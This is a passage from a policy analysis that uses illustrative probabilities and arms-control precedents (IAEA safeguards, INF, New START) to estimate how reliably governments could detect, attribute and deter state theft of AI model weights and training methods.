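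The IAEA's 2001 glossary also gives target times for detecting a diversion. The target is within one month for the most sensitive material, such as separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for material such as low-enriched uranium. These targets roughly follow the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, which ranges from 7–10 days for plutonium metal up to a year for low-enriched uranium.

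By the same reasoning, governments would have only days to catch a theft of model weights, because a thief with suitable hardware can run them almost immediately. Governments might have months to catch the theft of a training method, because the thief still has to train a model with it. Weight theft would therefore give them the least time, even though it leaves the most evidence.

### The chance of proving a single theft

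Proving a violation from the victim's evidence requires four steps to succeed. The chance that all four do is the product of each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. The values here are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them for AI developers.

| Step | Illustrative chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| The victim notices the intrusion | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| The victim recognises a theft of AI technology | 0.8 | 0.40 |
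| The victim reports it to a government | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| The government attributes it to a state | 0.6 | 0.17 |

On these values, a government would prove about one theft in six.

Some of the values are probably too high. In Mandiant's caseload, victims themselves found about three in five of the discovered intrusions that attackers did not announce. At that rate, victims would notice half of *all* thefts only if the detected share d were 0.5 / 0.6, or 83 per cent, which is hard to believe when the thieves are spies. The 0.6 for attribution also looks optimistic, because three American agencies named six Chinese firms in the distillation case but did not show that Beijing had directed them.

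Other values are just as easy to defend. Pessimistic values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2 give less than 1 per cent, while optimistic values of 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 give 45 per cent, which is still below the IAEA's medium level.

The comparison with the IAEA has to include attribution. Inspectors who find plutonium missing from a reactor already know which state is responsible for it, but a developer that finds an intruder usually does not know who sent them. The figure to compare with the IAEA's 20, 50 and 90 per cent is therefore 17 per cent, which accounts for attribution, rather than the 28 per cent of thefts that a government would hear about.

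The Arms Control Association multiplies probabilities in a similar way for a secret nuclear test, and the result is much more favourable to the verifier. To hide an underground explosion, a state would have to succeed at six tasks, including trapping the radioactive gases, concealing the excavated rock from satellites and keeping the seismic signal weak. If it had a 90 per cent chance of success at each, it would have about a 50 per cent chance (0.9⁶) of hiding one test and about a 15 per cent chance of hiding three.

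To prove a theft, a government must succeed at all four steps, whereas a secret tester is exposed if it fails once. With a 90 per cent chance of success at each step, the government would prove only 66 per cent of thefts (0.9⁴). To reach the IAEA's high level, it would need a chance of more than 97 per cent at every step.

### Adding what outsiders find

Outsiders such as intelligence services and security firms can expose a theft that the victim missed. Suppose, again for illustration, that they have a 0.3 chance of both discovering a theft and establishing which state was behind it. If their success does not depend on the victim's, the violation stays unproven only when both fail:

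chance of proof = 1 − (0.83 × 0.7) ≈ 0.42.

That is two and a half times the figure for the victim alone and close to the IAEA's medium level. But the 0.3 is even more speculative than the other values, because outside discoveries in arms control have often been accidental. Ifft (2014) recalls in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* that a dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. The Soviet Union's illegal anthrax production came to light after a leak killed people living nearby.

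The INF Treaty gave American inspectors extensive access to Soviet missile sites, yet the United States did not know about 72 Soviet-made missiles in Eastern Europe. According to Hafemeister, it first learned of such missiles in early 1990, when East Germany announced it was destroying its own. The Soviet Union said it had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect, but the United States concluded that the Soviet Union had "probably" violated the treaty.

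The formula also assumes that victims and outsiders have different blind spots. In practice, both find careless thieves more easily than careful ones. In the next table, the averages are still 0.17 and 0.3, but half of the thefts are careless and half are careful.

| Kind of theft | Proven through the victim | Proven through outsiders | Proven either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
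| Careful | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The average falls only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39. But for a state that knows it is careful, the relevant figure is 0.14, which is below even the IAEA's low level despite the addition of outsiders. The combined chance would be 0.30 if outsiders proved every theft that victims could prove, and 0.47 if the two groups never proved the same theft.

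Cooperation between victims and outsiders could raise the figure above 0.47. The calculation requires them to prove the case separately, but in practice a secret tip can lead a victim to evidence that it can show others.

### Why one theft may be enough

A state that steals repeatedly runs a growing risk. If each of n thefts has the same independent chance p of ending in proof, then

chance that at least one is proven = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

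If p is 0.17, the chance of catching at least one of five thefts is about 0.6, and it takes 13 thefts to raise that chance to 0.9. With outsiders' help and p at 0.42, five thefts are enough to reach 0.9. Baker's standard is harder to meet because a pattern requires more than one proven case. With 13 thefts and p at 0.17, the chance of proving at least two is about 0.68.

Thefts by the same state are unlikely to be independent, since a method that escaped notice once will probably do so again. If the state is equally likely to be careless or careful, the table's figures give an average probability of 70 per cent, instead of 90, of proving at least one of 13 thefts. A careful state would have to steal 57 times before its chance of exposure reached 90 per cent. But one discovery can expose earlier thefts, as happened when Google searched its engineer's old network records.

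The formula for repeated thefts is of little help if the violator needs only one. A single complete copy of a leading model's weights is a working model, and a single document can contain a training method. Arms controllers could usually expect a cheat to need more than one violation. The Arms Control Association notes that a state would need several secret nuclear tests to change a weapon's design, and that each test would add to the risk of discovery.

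Nitze made a similar argument about hidden missiles. In a December 1987 speech, reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), he admitted that inspectors could not guarantee that the Soviet Union had hidden no missiles. But he argued that it could not test such missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing. The press report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* quotes him telling senators that a secret force would therefore have "steadily decreasing reliability".

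A stolen model has no such weakness. The thief can test it privately as often as it likes, and the model does not degrade with use. Running it takes chips and electricity, but a country with an AI industry already uses large amounts of both in its data centres, so one more model would not stand out.

Stolen models go out of date, so a state that wanted to keep up with foreign developers through theft alone would have to steal each new generation, and its risk of being caught would grow as the formula describes. But a state with capable laboratories of its own might close a gap with just one theft and then stop.

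### How soon the proof would arrive

Effective verification also requires the evidence to arrive in time. Suppose that discovery times for state thefts follow an exponential distribution, which means that an undiscovered intruder has the same chance of discovery every day. With Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage, the share of eventually discovered cases that come to light within t days is

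F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/122).

For 30 days, this gives about 16 per cent. Multiplying that by the illustrative 0.17 gives the share of all thefts that a government would both prove and learn about in time, if it could complete the later steps instantly.

| Deadline | Share of discovered cases that surface in time | Share of all thefts proven in time |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 16% | 3% |
| Three months | 40% | 7% |
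| One year | 87% | 15% |

With a one-month deadline like the IAEA's for plutonium, 97 per cent of thefts would escape timely proof.

The exponential assumption is rough, and it fits Mandiant's full caseload badly. The median time to detection there is 14 days. An exponential distribution with that median would have 29 per cent of cases surfacing within a week and almost none after six months, but the actual shares were about 42 and 12 per cent. If espionage cases also include more very quick and very slow discoveries than an exponential distribution predicts, more than 16 per cent of them would surface in the first month, but more would also take over a year.

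Two other simplifications have opposite effects. Dwell time starts when the intruder gets in, and the theft may happen much later, so the delay between theft and discovery can be shorter than the table implies. But the later steps also take time. In the SolarWinds case, investigators still disagreed about attribution after two months.

A government's options after timely proof of a violation are also less clear than they were for missiles. It cannot recover a copied file. If it learned within weeks that a rival had stolen a training method, it could still try to restrict the rival's access to the chips needed to use that method. If the rival had stolen weights and already had enough chips to run them, the victim's government could at most use a quick discovery to learn what model it now faced and perhaps prevent the next theft.

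### What silence proves

Governments will mostly have to interpret the absence of evidence. Suppose that an analyst starts with even odds that a rival state has committed one theft, and that a year or more then passes without any proof of it. If false accusations never occur, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of cheating as

(0.5 × 0.83) / (0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.45.

Because of the silence, the analyst lowers the probability from 50 to 45 per cent. If the government has heard of no thefts at all, even by unknown culprits, the relevant chance is 0.28 instead of 0.17, and the probability falls to 42 per cent.

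| What the analyst suspects | Chance of proof if it happened | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| One theft, a month ago | 0.03 | 49% |
| One theft, with ample time to surface | 0.17 | 45% |
| The same, with outsiders' help | 0.42 | 37% |
| Five thefts, without outsiders' help | 0.61 | 28% |
| A diversion under IAEA inspection at the high level | 0.90 | 9% |

A year with no detected theft changes the analyst's original opinion only a little, especially about a single theft. Someone who began 90 per cent sure that the rival was stealing would still be 88 per cent sure, so officials who distrust the other side and officials who trust it could both take the same year as support for their view.

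Negative results can be much more informative when they come from inspections. New START, the American-Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, allowed up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads. The U.S. *Senate Executive Report 111-6* argues that a few years of such inspections without a problem could justify confidence that Russia was not cheating significantly.

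For example, if a tenth of the missiles carried extra warheads, ten random checks would miss all of them with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and thirty checks would miss them with a probability of 4 per cent. At ten checks a year, an analyst who initially thought such a violation as likely as not would put its probability at 26 per cent after one year of clean inspections and 4 per cent after three.

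When the inspectors report "no problem", they have looked for one. When a developer reports nothing, it could mean that nobody tried to steal from it, that it didn't look in the right place, or that it decided to keep quiet. A developer would give its government more information by reporting every quarter what it had searched for, even when it found nothing.

Accusations need the same scrutiny, because a government can blame a state for a theft that a private criminal committed or that never happened. The IAEA usually keeps its false-alarm probability around 1 per cent. Suppose a government achieves the same rate, and there is a one in ten chance that the rival has committed a theft. With a detection probability of 0.9, an accusation would be correct 91 per cent of the time. With a detection probability of 0.17, it would be correct only 65 per cent of the time, because there would be far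 fewer true accusations and just as many false ones.

### Which step matters most

Because the four chances multiply, raising any one of them by a given proportion would raise the chance that governments prove a theft by the same proportion. Noticing has the most room for improvement. If victims noticed every theft, the overall chance would rise from 0.17 to 0.34. Perfect attribution would raise it only to 0.28, perfect reporting to 0.24 and perfect recognition to 0.21.

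The weakest step also depends on what the thief takes. These values are illustrative too, but they reflect how much evidence each kind of theft tends to leave.

| What the thief takes | Noticed | Recognised | Reported | Attributed to a state | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| A design document | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| A memorised method | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
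| Outputs for distillation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

Providers already notice distillation, and the difficulty is connecting the companies to the state, so better monitoring would barely help. If the stolen method was memorised, a government that perfected the last three steps would still prove only one theft in twenty.

Three often-discussed measures would improve different steps.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Proven through the victim | With outsiders at 0.3 |
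|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Mandatory reporting | Reported rises to 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Longer log retention | Recognised rises to 0.9, attributed to 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Independent testing, followed by repairs | Noticed rises to 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| All three | All of the above | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Each measure adds only a few percentage points, but together they multiply the victim's figure by two and a half. With outsiders' help, the result passes the IAEA's medium level but remains far below the high one.

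*Mandatory reporting* is probably the easiest, since it requires a law rather than a technical advance. It would have obliged OpenAI to tell the authorities about the 2023 theft from its forum. But a company that has to report whatever it finds may look less hard. In this example, the share of thefts that victims notice would have to fall from 50 to 37 per cent to cancel the gain. The law could reduce this temptation by keeping reports confidential and protecting companies that report promptly from penalties.

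Log retention may matter more than the table suggests. The IAEA bases part of its detection probability on how long evidence of an event persists, because an inspector who arrives too late will find nothing. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, but on the exponential assumption only 40 per cent of discovered spies are discovered within that time. In the other 60 per cent of cases, the records of the spy's first day are gone before the discovery. Keeping logs for a year would preserve the first day's records until discovery in 87 per cent of all discovered cases.

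This casts doubt on the 0.8 for recognition, at least for developers with ordinary logs. If victims could recognise a theft only when the first day's records survived, the value would be 0.4 and the product about 0.08. Those figures are too low for thieves who take the data late in their stay, but they show how much the example assumes about record-keeping.

*Independent testing* helps directly by finding weaknesses that the developer then fixes, though it does not catch any real thieves. It would also replace the least certain value in the chain, the share of intrusions that victims notice, with a measurement. The optimist puts that share at 70 per cent and the pessimist at 20, which explains a good part of the more than fiftyfold difference between their results. A government might reasonably refuse to sign a pledge on the pessimist's figures and accept one on the optimist's, so learning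 which is closer to the truth could be more useful than a modest improvement in security.

Attribution is harder to improve by regulation. A government could accept weaker evidence, but that would increase false accusations as well as true ones. The Arms Control Association describes a compromise in which American officials speak of a "violation", a "probable violation" or a "possible violation", depending on their confidence. A pledge could use similar grades, with a "possible violation" leading to a request for an explanation.

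### Can heavy penalties make up for weak detection?

A low chance of proof may still deter a state if the consequences of getting caught are bad enough. Gottemoeller (2010), in *The New START Treaty*, told senators that deterrence is strongest when detection is likely, cheating brings little benefit and the potential consequences are severe. The U.S. Senate made a similar argument for New START, saying that Russia was unlikely to break a major limit unless it thought the odds of getting caught were quite low, because the United States could respond by quickly putting more warheads on its own missiles and bombers.

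A state that weighs only the benefit of a theft (B), the penalty (L) and the chance of proof (p) will refrain when p × L is greater than B. The thief keeps a stolen file even after exposure, so proving the theft does not reduce B. Under Nitze's standard, by contrast, detection comes early enough to remove the benefit, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

| Chance of proof, p | Penalty needed if the violator keeps the benefit | Penalty needed if detection removes it |
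|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 5.9 × B | 4.9 × B |
| 0.42 | 2.4 × B | 1.4 × B |
| 0.90 | 1.1 × B | 0.1 × B |

With p at 0.17, the penalty has to harm the thief about six times as much as the theft benefits it to deter the theft. A penalty that large is conceivable for a document that saves a laboratory a few weeks, but much harder to imagine for a model that a government considers decisive for its security. Few sanctions would harm a large country six times as much as such a model would benefit it.

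Deterrence depends on the chance of being caught that the violator *believes* it faces. A state that suspects a foreign spy in its own laboratory may hold back even if there is none, and a defender can encourage such suspicions by keeping its capabilities secret. But a state that has stolen several times without consequences will lower its estimate, based on thefts its victims do not know about. The IAEA expects greater detection capabilities to deter more, although it considers the effect essentially impossible to quantify.

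The objection to heavy penalties is that a government has to impose them in public. Broad sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, and they work best when joined by allies, who will want evidence. If q is the chance that a government carries out the penalty after attributing a theft, the thief's expected loss is p × q × L.

Increasing L tends to reduce q, because officials demand stronger proof before taking drastic action. Suppose a government would impose a penalty of 6 × B in 80 per cent of proven cases, but a penalty of 12 × B in only 30 per cent. The expected penalty is then 0.17 × 0.8 × 6 × B, or about 0.8 × B, in the first case and about 0.6 × B in the second. Doubling the penalty therefore weakens deterrence, and neither penalty is enough, because both expected values are below B.

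Experience with arms control gives some reason to expect a low q. Ifft calls effective responses to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* reports that many Cold War analysts opposed treaties with the Soviet Union because they thought the United States would lack the means or the political will to respond, even to violations it detected.

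Some penalties don't require public proof. A government can tighten export controls, withdraw from other cooperation or retaliate secretly based on intelligence it will never publish. It can also tell the violator privately what it knows. The threat of sanctions apparently helped persuade China to negotiate in 2015.

These options make the reply inconclusive, but they have drawbacks. Secret retaliation does not warn other states, and if the attribution is wrong, the accused state has no chance to clear its name and may retaliate for what it sees as an unprovoked attack. Export controls also lose their force as a threat once a government has imposed them for other reasons, because a state that already expects the strictest controls has little more to lose by stealing.

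Penalties can probably compensate for weak detection of some violations. They are most plausible against large or repeated thefts of weights, where the evidence may be good enough to persuade allies. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, made a similar distinction for arms control, saying that verification deters significant secret violations but not minor stretching of the limits or self-serving readings of ambiguous terms. If a government tolerated distillation through private companies without ordering it, verification would likewise not deter it unless the pledge clearly covered it.

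When an employee memorises a method, the chance of proving the theft is 0.006, so the penalty would have to be about 160 times the benefit. A threat on that scale would not be credible, so the pledge would do little to deter such a theft.
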